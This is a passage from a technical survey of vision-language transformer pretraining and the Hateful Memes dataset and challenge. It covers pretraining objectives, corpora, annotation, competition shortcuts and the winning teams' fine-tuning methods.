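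The plan has to assign the weight of every word to some part of the picture, even if the word has no counterpart there. This does little harm with descriptive captions, but it suits text like that of the skunk meme much less, since almost none of its words refer to anything visible.

Oscar works through its object tags. In its masked token loss, the program hides 15% of the caption words and tags together, and the model recovers them as in MLM. For the second objective, Li, Yin and colleagues replace the tags of a picture with those of another picture half of the time. The example might then come with "man, wave, surfboard" instead of "woman, cat, car", while the caption and the region features stay the same. From the CLS vector, the model predicts whether the tags are genuine (y = 1) or replaced (y = 0):

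L_C = −E log p(y | f(h′, w))

Here h′ is the tags and region features together, w is the caption, and f is the classifier on the CLS vector. The caption always matches the region features, so this objective trains the model to detect wrong tags but not wrong captions. Pretraining with tags raised the VQA score from 70.9 to 71.7 and the share of captions that the model retrieved correctly on the first attempt from 84.4% to 88.4%. The comparison removed the tags entirely, so it does not isolate the effect of this second objective.

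About a third of LXMERT's pretraining sentences are questions, such as "What colour is the car?" When the question matches the picture, the model also has to choose the answer from a list of 9,500. Tan and Bansal add this task for the last ten of twenty passes over the data. Compared with twenty passes without the task, this raised accuracy from 68.9 to 69.9 on VQA and from 72.4 to 74.9 on NLVR2. The gain on NLVR2 is more informative, because the pretraining data included VQA's questions but nothing from NLVR2.

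Yu and colleagues objected that ordinary MLM hides words at random and so spends effort on words like "is" and "a". For ERNIE-ViL they first run a parser over the caption, which turns it into a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes and relationships. The example yields the objects "woman", "cat" and "car", the attributes "little", "white" and "brown", and the relationships "putting" and "on top of". The program then hides 30% of these items. When it hides an attribute it leaves the object visible, and when it hides a relationship it leaves both objects visible. For an attribute a of an object o, the loss is

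L_attr = −E log P(w_a | w_o, w_∖a, v)

If "on top of" is missing from a caption, "under" fits the grammar equally well, and only the picture rules it out. Scene-graph prediction raised scores by 0.7 points on both VQA and RefCOCO+ and by 2.2 points on image retrieval. Yu and colleagues also tested the models directly by hiding words for objects and relationships in captions from another collection, Flickr30K. The model correctly restored 50.7% of relationships, up from 47.6%, and 58.3% of objects, up from 57.1%, which are modest gains on the skill that the objective trains.

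### What each objective added to UNITER

Chen and colleagues pretrained the base UNITER on the same data with different combinations of tasks, compared the resulting models on five tests, and added the five scores into one total. Three of the scores appear here beside the total, which also includes the scores for image and text retrieval.

| Pretraining | VQA | NLVR2 | RefCOCO+ | Total of five tests |
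|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 67.0 | 51.0 | 68.7 | 314.3 |
| MLM on text only (BERT) | 69.4 | 50.9 | 68.8 | 346.2 |
| region feature regression only | 69.0 | 52.2 | 68.5 | 344.7 |
| ITM only | 70.0 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 385.3 |
| MLM only | 71.3 | 74.8 | 72.9 | 386.1 |
| MLM and ITM | 71.6 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 393.0 |
| MLM, ITM, two region tasks | 71.9 | 76.9 | 74.5 | 400.0 |
| the same, plus word-region alignment | 72.5 | 76.9 | 74.8 | 400.9 |

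A single objective that ties words to pictures brings most of the benefit. MLM with images raises the total score across the tests by 40 points over text-only MLM, and ITM alone does almost as well. The models stay near chance on NLVR2 without either objective. Adding all the other objectives to MLM raises the total by another 15 points, or about 3 per test. Of the three region objectives, the one using the detector's full probabilities worked best in combination with MLM and ITM, scoring 397.1, compared with 396.2 for feature regression and 394.0 for plain classification.

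Word-region alignment adds one point to the total, mostly on VQA. Repeating a model's pretraining can shift a single score by that much, so the table is weak evidence that alignment helps. The evidence for training on text and images together is far stronger than that for any of the refinements.

For the results in the table, UNITER hides either words or regions in a given example, never both. Otherwise the program would sometimes hide the word "cat" and the cat's region together, and the model would have to guess the word without the evidence it should learn to use. If the program hid 15% of each side independently, this would happen in 15% of the cases in which the word is hidden. With both region tasks but without word-region alignment, hiding both sides at random lowered the total from 400.0 to 396.5, and all five scores fell by between 0.2 and 1.4 points.

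### VILLA, or training against the worst small change

Gan, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Large-Scale Adversarial Training for Vision-and-Language Representation Learning*, kept UNITER's architecture, data and tasks but changed how the model is trained. Their method, VILLA, adds a small perturbation δ to the input vectors, chosen to raise the loss as much as possible, and trains the model to give the right answer anyway. It perturbs either the word embeddings or the region features, not both at once, and never alters the words or pixels themselves.

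For a classifier with the score σ(w·x + b), the worst change of length ε can be worked out by hand. It moves x directly against w, which lowers w·x by ε times the length of w. If w has length 2 and ε is 0.1, the sum inside σ drops by 0.2. An example that the classifier still gets right after this change lies more than ε from the boundary between the two classes.

A transformer has no such formula, so the program searches for the change in steps. It begins with a small random δ, computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest, moves δ a little that way, and scales it back if its length exceeds ε. The same calculation also yields the gradients for the model's weights. VILLA adds these up over the steps and updates the weights once at the end, which wastes none of the computation. The full objective has three parts:

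L = L_std + R_at + α · R_kl

L_std is the ordinary loss, R_at is the sum of the loss under the worst disturbance of the image and the loss under the worst disturbance of the text, and α is a weight. R_kl penalises any change in the model's output probabilities between the clean and the disturbed input, even when the answer stays right.

Gan and colleagues trained the base model normally for 100,000 steps and then with perturbations for another 100,000. They applied the perturbations in both MLM and ITM, and again in fine-tuning. The large UNITER's score rose from 74.0 to 74.9 on VQA and from 62.8 to 65.7 on VCR.

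Adversarial training usually serves to defend a model against deliberate attacks, but VILLA uses it to improve scores on ordinary inputs. It assumes that perturbing the input leaves the right answer the same. VILLA's objective doesn't directly train the model to respond to benign confounders, where a change to the input does alter the right answer.

### Where the pairs come from

Most of the pretraining data comes from four corpora. COCO consists of photographs of everyday scenes from Flickr. Crowd workers marked objects from 80 common categories in them and later wrote five captions for each photograph. Crowd workers also annotated Visual Genome, describing many small parts of each picture separately. The part used to pretrain UNITER has about 50 descriptions per image. Tan and Bansal count 51,000 photographs that belong to both corpora.

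The other two datasets take their images and existing captions from the web. Conceptual Captions pairs images with their alt text, the description a website provides for people who cannot see the image. An automatic pipeline collected and filtered 3.3 million such pairs. SBU Captions contains about a million photographs with captions gathered in a similar way.

| Model | COCO captions | Visual Genome descriptions | Conceptual Captions | SBU Captions | Other |
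|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisualBERT | about 500,000 | – | – | – | – |
| VL-BERT | – | – | 3.3 million | – | books and Wikipedia, without images |
| ViLBERT | – | – | about 3 million | – | – |
| UNITER and VILLA | 533,000 | 5.06 million | 3.0 million | 990,000 | – |
| Oscar | 560,000 | – | 3.0 million | 840,000 | 145,000 Flickr30K captions; 1.95 million questions |
| LXMERT | 617,000 | 5.39 million | – | – | 3.17 million questions |
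| ERNIE-ViL | – | – | 3.0 million | 800,000 | COCO and Visual Genome for one large version |

The number of image-text pairs in a pretraining set can be misleading because many pairs may share an image. LXMERT's 9.18 million pairs use only 180,000 different images, about 51 sentences for each, while Oscar's 6.5 million pairs use 4.1 million images. The web corpora also shrink as links break. Yu and colleagues could still obtain about 3.0 million of the 3.3 million pairs in Conceptual Captions, and Bugliarello and colleagues later obtained fewer. Two models pretrained on Conceptual Captions may therefore have seen slightly different data.

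The title of the 2018 paper that introduced Conceptual Captions calls the dataset "hypernymed", meaning that its developers replaced names in the alt text with hypernyms, or more general words. For example, a caption that named a minister and a summit might become "politician arrives for a meeting". This suits the dataset's original purpose, automatic captioning, because a system can't name a person whose face appeared rarely or never in its training data.

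Replacing the names in Conceptual Captions removes information that matters for memes. A model can learn from these captions what politicians typically look like and where they tend to stand, but not which face belongs to which politician. It can learn to connect pictures of ruins and soldiers with "war", but not with a particular war. BERT's training text included Wikipedia, so if a meme's text names a dictator, the model can draw on whatever BERT learned about that name. If the meme only shows the dictator's face above an innocent sentence, nothing in Conceptual Captions connects the face to the dictator's name or crimes.

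COCO and Visual Genome help little with this gap, because their captions describe ordinary scenes and refer to most people only as "a man" or "a woman". Replacing names also does not remove the stereotypes in the captions.

### Similar data or more data

Pretraining VisualBERT on COCO captions alone raised its score by 3.9 points on NLVR2 but by only 0.6 points on VQA, even though the VQA questions are about COCO photographs.

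Chen and colleagues pretrained UNITER on COCO and Visual Genome, which supply the photographs for most of the standard tests, and separately on the two web corpora. The web corpora contain about 4 million images and the other two roughly 200,000, but pretraining on COCO and Visual Genome gave a higher total score over the five tests, 400.9 against 396.9. Using all four corpora raised the total to 405.2.

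In *Are we pretraining it right?*, a team from Facebook AI and Georgia Tech varied this similarity on purpose. They pretrained VisualBERT and ViLBERT on COCO captions, on the questions and answers from VQA, or on a part of Conceptual Captions cut down to the size of COCO. They then fine-tuned each model on four tasks. VQA shares its images with COCO. VizWiz has questions that blind people asked about photographs they had taken. SNLI-VE, whose images come from Flickr like COCO's, asks whether a statement follows from a picture. In MM-IMDB, the model assigns genres to a film from its poster and plot outline, which resembles none of the pretraining data. The models without image-text pretraining still started from BERT's weights. These are the results for VisualBERT, with accuracy for the first three tasks and, for the last, micro-F1, which balances missed genres against wrongly assigned ones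 over all the films together:

| Pretrained on | VQA | VizWiz | SNLI-VE | MM-IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no image-text pairs | 68.3 | 52.5 | 75.9 | 68.1 |
| COCO | 69.9 | 53.2 | 77.6 | 66.5 |
| VQA questions and answers | 69.3 | 53.4 | 77.2 | 66.5 |
| part of Conceptual Captions | 68.6 | 52.6 | 77.4 | 67.0 |

Pretraining helped on the first three tasks, most when the data resembled the task in images or language. On the film posters, every kind of pretraining lowered the score. ViLBERT showed a similar pattern, with one worse result on SNLI-VE, where pretraining on Conceptual Captions reduced its accuracy from 75.2% to 69.4%.

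On VQA, both models did worse after pretraining on all of Conceptual Captions than after pretraining on COCO, even though COCO is about a tenth of the size. The team then trained a captioning program on COCO and used it to write new captions for the pictures in Conceptual Captions. The models did better with these captions than with the originals, though still not as well as with COCO. Since the pictures were the same, the improvement came from the captions. Hendricks, Mellor and colleagues (2021) pretrained models on six datasets and tested them, without fine-tuning, on finding images for a caption. They likewise found that noise in the data and the similarity of its language to the task were important indicators of performance.

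Some of these effects are small, and one comparison is nearly circular because VQA was both a pretraining dataset and the test task. The result for film posters is the most relevant to memes, because a poster with a plot outline, like a meme, combines a designed image with text that doesn't simply describe it.

There is less evidence on memes, and it is mixed. Velioglu and Rose (2020) describe the third-place entry in *Detecting Hate Speech in Memes Using Multimodal Deep Learning Approaches*. They report that VisualBERT did noticeably better on the memes after pretraining on Conceptual Captions than after pretraining on COCO. The architecture was the same in both cases, but they give no figures for the comparison.

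Sandulescu (2020), in *Detecting Hateful Memes Using a Multimodal Deep Ensemble*, also found that single-stream models pretrained on Conceptual Captions did best. LXMERT, which was pretrained only on images from COCO and Visual Genome, did poorly. Yet Sandulescu attributes UNITER's lead over the other models to COCO, because COCO's captions are cleaner and the memes are also of high quality. This is a guess, since UNITER was also pretrained on Visual Genome and SBU, and its pretraining tasks differ from VL-BERT's. Sandulescu proposes pretraining VL-BERT on COCO as future work, which would test the explanation.

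The two views are compatible if variety matters more than polish when no corpus resembles the task. COCO shows everyday scenes, while the pictures in Conceptual Captions come from all over the web, as those in memes do. The film-poster results weakly support this reading. Of the three kinds of pretraining, Conceptual Captions hurt both models least on that task, but its lead over the next best was at most half a point.

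Baselines by Kiela and colleagues, reprinted by Sandulescu, suggest that neither corpus makes much difference. These baselines are a few points lower than the figures given earlier. On the test memes, VisualBERT's AUROC was 71.4 with COCO pretraining and 71.3 without it, although COCO pretraining raised it by 3.4 points on the smaller validation set. Pretraining on Conceptual Captions lowered ViLBERT's test AUROC from 70.5 to 70.0. Some competitors pretrained their models again on the memes to bring the pretraining data closer to the task.

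## The Hateful Memes dataset and competition

Entrants in the Hateful Memes Challenge fine-tuned pretrained models on memes that Facebook AI had made for the purpose. The way Facebook AI made them gave the dataset some unusual properties and one serious fault, which affect how to interpret the scores.

### Rebuilding real memes

Kiela and colleagues started with more than a million images posted in public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that were not memes left 162,000. Annotators from an outside company then discarded non-English memes and those with content such as nudity, self-harm or calls to violence. They also removed memes containing slurs, on the grounds that a slur is hateful whatever picture it appears on. About 46,000 candidates remained.

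Because nobody knew who had created these memes, Facebook AI could not republish them. The annotators instead searched Getty Images for a stock photograph that would preserve each meme's meaning when combined with the original text. If they found one, they used a custom tool to lay the text over it. Otherwise, they discarded the meme.

This had two advantages besides the licence. The tool recorded the exact wording, so entrants received each meme's text without recognition errors. The same program also produced every meme, so a classifier could not use a typeface or some other trace of a meme's origin as a clue. The drawback is that a meme built around a particular cartoon or film still is hard to reproduce with stock photographs, and such memes are probably rarer in the dataset than online. One reviewer of the dataset paper by Kiela and colleagues thought that using a single tool might limit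 how well models generalise to real memes, and another asked whether Getty's pictures had introduced a bias of their own.

### Deciding what is hateful

Kiela and colleagues define hate speech as a "direct or indirect attack on people based on characteristics" such as religion, caste, race, nationality, immigration status, sex, sexual orientation, gender identity or disability. The definition covers the forms of attack listed earlier, from dehumanising language to mockery of hate crimes. It makes the same exceptions for attacks on terrorist groups and for attacks on famous people that are based on other grounds.

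The definition resembles Facebook's public rules, but Facebook AI's *The Hateful Memes Challenge README* states that the annotators did not work for Facebook or apply its hate speech policy. Even a classifier that reproduced their labels perfectly would therefore not be enforcing any actual platform's policy.

Each annotator had four hours of training and completed three pilot rounds with feedback. Three annotators rated every rebuilt meme as 1 (definitely hateful), 2 (not sure) or 3 (definitely not hateful), and the majority decided the label. If they disagreed strongly, for instance with two votes of 1 and one of 3, the meme went to experts. If the experts also disagreed, Kiela and colleagues discarded it. The dataset therefore lacks the most contested memes, which a moderator would still have to judge.

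Even so, agreement was only moderate. Kiela and colleagues measured it with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

The kappa for agreement between annotators was 67.2%. If annotators call half of the memes hateful, chance agreement is 50%, and this kappa means that two annotators agree on about 84% of memes.

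In the development set, which entrants used to check their models, 47% of the hateful memes attacked a race or ethnicity and 39% a religion. Gender came next with 15%. A meme can attack several groups. The most common forms of attack were comparisons with criminals, negative stereotypes and mockery of hate crimes, each making up 14 to 17%.

Facebook AI acknowledged that the training set contained misclassified memes. It expected such errors to be very rare in the development set and the seen test set, and it promised to take extra care with the unseen test set. It did not claim that all annotators would agree on any particular label.

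### Confounders and the five kinds of meme

To make the benign confounders, annotators looked for the smallest change to each hateful meme's picture, and separately to its text, that would make the meme harmless. If they found both changes, the meme counted as multimodal hate, because neither part was hateful alone. Otherwise it counted as unimodal hate, nearly always because the text was hateful with any picture. The unimodal category may include some memes whose text was not hateful in itself but for which annotators failed to find a suitable photograph.

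The dataset has five kinds of memes: multimodal hate, unimodal hate, harmless copies of hateful memes with the picture replaced, harmless copies with the text replaced, and random harmless memes. The harmless copies are called confounders. "Dishwasher", which sexist memes use for women, has a relative frequency of 0.03 in multimodal hate and 0.05 in the confounders with a replaced picture, so a text model that learned to flag the word would flag those confounders too.

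### What the splits ask of a model

The 2021 competition report by Kiela and colleagues gives the following splits. Other papers' tables differ by about a dozen hateful memes in the training set.

| Split | Memes | Hateful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 8,500 | 3,019 | 36% |
| Development, seen | 500 | about half | about 50% |
| Development, unseen | 540 | about 200 | 37% |
| Test, seen | 1,000 | about half | about 50% |
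| Test, unseen | 2,000 | 750 | 38% |

The seen sets came with the original dataset, and Facebook AI added the unseen ones for the competition. Together, the two development sets offer less data than their sizes suggest. In *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?*, a thread on the competition's forum, ipr999 asked why 9,540 labelled memes would not be enough to train a good model. Another entrant replied that the two development sets were almost identical.

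Labeling every meme harmless would give an accuracy of about 50% on the seen test set and 62.5% on the unseen one, so accuracies on the two sets are not directly comparable. The prize winners' accuracies of 70 to 75% are therefore closer to a trivial baseline than they appear.

The sets differ more in the kind of hate they contain. Most of the hateful training memes are hateful through their text alone. By design, one in five hateful memes in the seen test set is unimodal, while all 750 in the unseen test set depend on the combination of picture and text. A model can reduce its training loss a good deal by learning hateful phrases, but those phrases are nearly useless on the unseen test set, which decided the prizes. The model has to learn how picture and text interact from fewer than 1,510 hateful examples, while most of the hateful examples train it to ignore the picture.

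The baselines show the effect. On the unseen set, Kiela and colleagues measured an AUROC of 62.65 for BERT with the text alone, more than six points below its 69.0 on the seen test set. VisualBERT pretrained on COCO lost less than one point, falling from 75.4 to 74.59.

AUROC is an average over the hateful memes, so a change in the mix of those memes can produce such a drop by itself. In an invented example, a text model ranks an openly hateful meme above 95% of harmless memes, but a subtler one above only 62%. If one in five hateful memes is openly hateful, the model's AUROC is 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.62, or about 0.69. If none are, it is 0.62. This drop is close to BERT's, though the harmless memes in the two sets may also differ. A score of 62.65 is still well above the 50 of random guessing, so the wording gives some indication of whether a meme is hateful even when no text is hateful on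 its own. This may be because certain subjects come up more often in hateful memes and their copies than in random harmless ones.

Two reviewers criticised the dataset's small size, and one worried about judging progress on only 1,000 memes. For a model whose true accuracy is 70%, the standard error on 1,000 memes is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or 1.4 percentage points, so its measured accuracy would usually fall between 67% and 73%. With 2,000 memes, the range narrows to between 68% and 72%. Many of the differences between vision-language models described earlier would fall within that range.

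### The human score

A separate group of annotators labelled the seen test set so that Kiela and colleagues could compare models with people. They matched the official labels on 84.7% of the memes. Different annotators labelled each of ten batches, and accuracy was between 83% and 87% in every batch. Since the official labels also come from annotators, the 84.7% measures how often trained people agree under the same definition, and it is close to the agreement implied by the kappa.

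Kiela and colleagues also reported a human AUROC of 82.65, but this is a much weaker basis for comparison. A person who labels memes as hateful or harmless gives only two scores, so many pairs of memes are tied. If an annotator is right about 85% of the hateful memes and 85% of the harmless ones, the hateful meme ranks higher in 72% of hateful-harmless pairs, lower in 2%, and ties in 26%. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.85.

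A model that makes exactly as many mistakes at its best cut-off also gets credit for how it orders the memes on each side of that cut-off, because its scores are graded. If its scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is about 0.93. Under the same assumption, a model with an AUROC of 0.8265 would correctly classify only 75% of the memes in an evenly split set.

A model can therefore beat the human AUROC while making far more mistakes than people do, and this appears to have happened in the competition. According to Facebook AI's *Hateful Memes Challenge winners* (2020), the best entry reached an AUROC of 0.845, above the human figure of 0.8265, although no prize winner came near the human accuracy of 84.7%. People and winners also judged different memes. With yes-or-no verdicts on an evenly split set, AUROC and accuracy are practically equal, so the two human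 figures cannot both come from one set of such verdicts.

### Two phases

Phase 1 served as practice. Entrants could submit predictions on the seen test set repeatedly over several months and see how they ranked. Only phase 2 counted for the prizes. DrivenData's moderator explained in *Can i submit now?* that phase 2 had allowed up to three submissions in total. Phase 1 stayed open until April 2021.

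DrivenData's rules allowed pretrained models and outside data if entrants held a licence permitting commercial use. Winners had to publish their code and a paper explaining their method. According to the competition report, phase 2 had 3,173 registered participants, of whom 105 submitted predictions.

New memes and a limit of three submissions make it much harder to tune a system to the test set. In late 2020, VentureBeat's *AI still struggles to recognize hateful memes, but it's slowly improving* reported accuracies of 83.4%, 85.6% and 85.8% for the top three systems on the phase 1 leaderboard, about as high as the human score. The phase 2 winners scored at least ten points lower. The missing unimodal hate may explain part of that gap, but months of feedback on the same 1,000 memes probably explain some of it.

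Some entrants had gone further and trained on the test memes through pseudo-labelling, a standard technique in which a model predicts labels for unlabelled examples and then trains on those predictions. During phase 2, ngcferreira asked in *Pseudo labeling* whether the rules permitted it. The moderator eventually ruled that using it on the test set broke the dataset's licence, but using it on other data was fine. One entrant replied that their team had been doing it with the seen test set for the whole month.

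### Reading a label off the other memes

The confounders stopped models from relying on the text or the picture alone, but they introduced another shortcut. Suppose a hateful meme combines photograph A with sentence 1. Its two confounders then fit into a grid:

| | Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph A | hateful | harmless |
| Photograph B | harmless | not in the dataset |

Of the three memes, only the hateful one shares its sentence with one of the others and its photograph with the other. Anyone who has all three can identify it by counting repeats, without understanding the words or the pictures. Entrants had all the memes in the test set, but not their labels.

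An entrant called qqerret explained on the forum that if two memes share a picture or a text and one is hateful, the other most likely is not. Even a single pair of related memes can therefore help an entrant raise the score. Suppose a model gives a hateful meme 0.62 and its confounder 0.58, and gives a second such pair 0.40 and 0.35. It orders each pair correctly but ranks the second hateful meme below the first confounder, so the AUROC is 3/4. Setting the higher score in each pair to 1 and the lower to 0 raises the AUROC to 1 without improving the model.

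Before the competition ended, one reviewer of the dataset paper had foreseen the problem, suspecting that a picture already used in a harmless meme would be more likely to be hateful when it appeared again. After reading the response to the review, the reviewer accepted that the skew might not be essential and asked only for an analysis of it.

When phase 2 closed, VictorCallejas complained in *Phase 2 Submissions Cheating?* that some entries had an AUROC of around 90, almost 20 points above Facebook AI's best published baseline. In a thread started by Greg, an entrant called ironbar described an ensemble chosen from about 2,000 trained models but said this was "not enough to achieve superhuman performance". Ironbar wrote that information about repeated texts and images could improve the scores "dramatically".

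Forum participants disagreed. Ironbar argued that no rule forbade using repeats, and others thought it was up to the organisers to set the right incentives. VictorCallejas pointed to a clause that allowed the organisers to disqualify entries designed to get around "the spirit of the Competition". Another participant objected that nobody in the real world uploads memes in pairs of hateful and harmless versions. That objection seems decisive for moderation, where a new meme arrives without its confounders.

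The organisers reviewed the top eligible scores and then updated the leaderboard. The winning score was 84.5, compared with the figures of around 90 that had started the dispute.

Using the pairs during training, by contrast, gives the model no information about the test labels. Several entrants tried it, with networks that compare two memes at a time or with a loss that pushes a hateful meme away from its confounders, and reported no improvement. Comparing test memes with one another did raise the scores. Ironbar, whose team had benefited from the repeats or at least knew their value, proposed a third phase with no repeated sentences or images, and a rule that each prediction may depend only on the meme in question, as is usual in speaker-recognition contests.

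## Adapting a pretrained model to memes

All five prize-winning teams started with weights that other researchers had pretrained and published, then fine-tuned them on the labelled memes. Sandulescu also trained large models from scratch, which did poorly, unsurprisingly given only 8,500 examples. The teams also altered the loss, output layer, input and training data. Few of these changes changed the AUROC by more than a point or two, and several gains on the development memes disappeared on the test memes.

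### The standard recipe

Velioglu and Rose put a new classification layer on VisualBERT's CLS vector, with one output for "harmless" and one for "hateful". The vector has 768 numbers, so the new layer has 2 × 768 + 2 = 1,538 parameters, compared with about 110 million in the transformer below it.

Fine-tuning adjusts both the new layer and the transformer to lower the cross-entropy loss, which is the ITM loss with "hateful" in place of "match".

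*A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) describes the competition's fourth-place entry, which used UNITER. Two later papers used the same data. *Caption Enriched Samples for Improving Hateful Memes Detection* (Blaier, Malkiel and Wolf, 2021) added generated captions to the memes, and *Hateful Memes Challenge* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of VisualBERT and UNITER.

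| Team | Models | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes over the training memes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muennighoff | VisualBERT, Oscar, UNITER | 0.00001 | 8 | 5 |
| Lippe and colleagues | UNITER | 0.00003 | 32 | at most 30 |
| Gao and colleagues | VisualBERT | 0.00005 | 32 | at most about 11 |
| Blaier and colleagues | VisualBERT, ViLBERT | 0.00005 | 32 | about 83 |

The learning rate sets the size of each adjustment to the weights. The teams keep it small, and raise it gradually from zero at the start, so that a few thousand memes do not overwrite what the transformer learned from its pretraining corpus. The new layer has not learned anything yet, so Muennighoff trained it at 500 times the transformer's rate in VisualBERT. Muennighoff also averaged the weights over the last quarter of training, which makes the final model depend less on the last few batches.

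Overfitting is the main danger. The base UNITER has about 10,000 parameters for every training meme and the large one about 36,000. Such networks can lower their training loss by memorising individual memes, which does not help them classify new ones. Lippe and colleagues found that the large versions of their models generalised worse than the base versions, and they used the base UNITER from then on. Larger versions do not always do worse, however, as Muennighoff's large ERNIE-ViL beat the base one by 3.6 points on the test memes.

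### Development scores and test scores

Entrants could make one submission a day in phase 1 and three in all in phase 2, so most comparisons between variants use only the development memes, which entrants could score themselves. An AUROC near 80 has a standard error of about 2 points on 500 memes, half of them hateful, and about 1.4 points on 1,000. Comparing two models on the same memes is more precise, because the same hard cases lower both scores, but a half-point difference from a single run is still weak evidence.

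Choosing a model by its development score also inflates that score. Gao and colleagues checked each VisualBERT every 50 batches and kept the version that did best on the 540 unseen development memes. They then scored it on the 2,000 unseen test memes:

| VisualBERT variant | Development | Test |
|---|---|---|
| COCO, focal loss | 74.7 | 75.5 |
| half of Conceptual Captions | 74.2 | 75.9 |
| COCO | 73.7 | 75.5 |
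| COCO, RoBERTa configuration | 73.6 | 75.6 |
| a tenth of Conceptual Captions | 73.3 | 76.5 |
| half of Conceptual Captions, focal loss | 73.0 | 76.3 |
| Facebook AI's baseline, from COCO | 72.7 | 76.8 |

All six variants beat the baseline on the development memes but fell below it on the test memes. The variant with the best development score was one of the two worst on the test.

The focal loss in the table is a variant of cross-entropy that gives more weight to hard examples. If p is the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, the loss is

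FL = −(1 − p)^γ log p

With γ = 2, focal loss reduces a meme's loss to 1% of its usual value when the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, and to 25% when the probability is 0.5. This raised the COCO model's score by one point on the development memes and left its test score unchanged. It lowered the Conceptual Captions model's score by 1.2 points on the development memes and raised it by 0.4 on the test. These differences look like noise.

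### Giving some memes more weight

Lippe and colleagues noticed that UNITER did well when a hateful meme's harmless copy had a new sentence, but poorly on pairs that share a sentence and differ in the picture. They made memes from such pairs three times as likely to enter a batch. The skunk meme and its copy with roses show why this might help. A model that ignores the picture must give both memes the same score. Because their labels are opposite, its best score is 0.5, which gives a loss of 0.69 per meme. Training can lower the pair's loss further only by using the picture.

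Their second change was to multiply the loss on hateful memes by 1.8. Harmless memes outnumber hateful ones by 64 to 36 in the training set, a ratio of about 1.8, so the two classes then count equally. There is a reason to expect little from this. If the true probability that a meme is hateful is p, the score that minimises the weighted loss is

1.8p / (1.8p + 1 − p)

With the weighting, a meme with p = 0.4 should score 0.55, and one with p = 0.5 should score 0.64. All scores rise, but their order stays the same, and AUROC depends only on the order. The weighting mainly affects accuracy at a fixed cut-off.

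A third change was aimed at the order itself. For each meme xᵢ, the program picks a partner x̃ᵢ with the opposite label. The partner is the meme with the same sentence and another picture if there is one, and otherwise a random meme. The margin ranking loss is

L_MR = Σ max(0, m − r · (f(xᵢ) − f(x̃ᵢ)))

where f(xᵢ) is the model's score for the meme, and r is 1 if xᵢ is the hateful one of the two and −1 if it is the harmless one. With a margin m of 0.1, a hateful meme at 0.62 and its partner at 0.58 add 0.06 to the loss, although their order is right. Once the gap reaches 0.1, the pair adds nothing. Lippe and colleagues added this term, multiplied by a constant, to the weighted cross-entropy. At test time the model scores each meme alone.

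| UNITER variant | Development | Test, seen |
|---|---|---|
| one model | 78.04 | 74.73 |
| ten models combined | 79.81 | – |
| ten models, tripled pairs | 79.64 | – |
| ten models, tripled pairs, hateful weight 1.8 | 80.01 | 78.60 |
| fifteen models, both changes | 80.65 | 79.06 |
| the same, plus margin ranking loss | 80.44 | 78.14 |

Lippe and colleagues credit the first two changes with helping the model to generalise, because the test score rose by almost four points. But that comparison is between a single model and an ensemble of ten. On the development memes, where they added the steps one at a time, combining the models raised the score by 1.8 points, tripling the pairs lowered it by 0.2, and weighting the hateful memes raised it by 0.4. The margin ranking loss lowered the score on both the development and test sets. Cross-entropy already trains the model to score hateful memes higher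 and harmless ones lower, so the extra term may have added little.

Lippe and colleagues also tried to reduce UNITER's reliance on words by changing the dropout inside the transformer. Dropout sets randomly chosen values to zero during training so that a network cannot depend on any one of them. They split the attention map into its four blocks and used more dropout in the text–text block than in the two that connect words with image regions. This did not improve the results either.

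### Reusing the matching layer

The standard recipe discards the output layers from pretraining. *Enhance Multimodal Transformer With External Label And In-Domain Pretrain* (Zhu, 2020), the report on the winning entry, instead keeps the output layer that UNITER trained for image-text matching. Zhu swapped the layer's two outputs, so that "match" became "benign" and "no match" became "hateful", and then fine-tuned as usual. This gave an AUROC of 77.8 on the development memes, compared with 76.5 for a randomly initialized layer.

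The swap is useful because text that simply describes its picture is usually harmless, while many hateful memes put words about one thing on a picture of another, such as a sentence about animals on a photograph of people. Accuracy was high from the start of fine-tuning, which supports the idea that the two tasks overlap. Matching also requires both the words and the picture, so Zhu expected starting from it to reduce the model's reliance on text.

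Mismatch is a poor guide to hate in other cases, as Zhu acknowledges. The skunk meme and its copy with roses are both mismatches, so the layer cannot at first tell them apart. It also at first misclassifies memes that put openly hateful text above a picture of the group it attacks, because the text and picture match. Fine-tuning has to correct both errors. The gain of 1.3 points comes from one comparison on 500 development memes, and no test score measures it separately.

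### Names for people and things

The hateful memes that Lippe and colleagues' model missed included ones about Muslims, wheelchair users and Anne Frank. The model could not identify whom the picture showed. Several teams therefore ran other programs on the images and passed the results to the transformer as text.

Zhu used Google's Web Entity Detection, which returns names that the web associates with an image, and FairFace, a classifier that assigns a race and a gender to each face. According to the team's summary in Fitzpatrick's *Meet the winners of the Hateful Memes Challenge*, they first erased the overlaid text and filled in the gaps so that the text would not interfere with the detectors. Each label then entered VL-BERT as an extra text token, whose image feature connected the label with the part of the picture it came from, for example "bowler hat" with the box around the hat.

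Zhu reports that entity labels gave VL-BERT a significant boost and ERNIE-ViL a noticeable one on the development memes, but made almost no difference to UNITER and Oscar or lowered their scores. Zhu offers two possible reasons. VL-BERT and ERNIE-ViL have explicit mechanisms for joining words with image regions, and they may represent language better, since VL-BERT also trained on plain text and ERNIE-ViL has a separate text stream. Oscar fits the first reason poorly, because its pretraining already supplied object names as text.

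Aggarwal, Liman and colleagues (2021), in *VL-BERT+*, rebuilt Zhu's VL-BERT for the related task of identifying the kind of group that a meme attacks. On 640 development memes, the AUROC was 0.91 with web entities alone and 0.92 with race and gender added. Labels for the emotions on people's faces raised the test score from 0.912 to 0.914. Every version compared used web entities, so the results don't show how much those contribute. They may well matter most, because in an ablation on the Hateful Memes data in *Disentangling Hate in Online Memes* (2021), a different classifier's performance fell more without entity labels than without demographic ones. The reverse was true on another meme collection.

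A race label alone is almost no help in telling whether a meme is hateful, so it can be useful only in combination with the words. *Memes in the Wild* (2021) found that a face classifier labelled 41.5% of the faces in the dataset's hateful memes as white, compared with 42.1% in its harmless ones. The shares for Black faces were 15.0% and 15.3%. There are also objections to guessing a person's race from a photograph.

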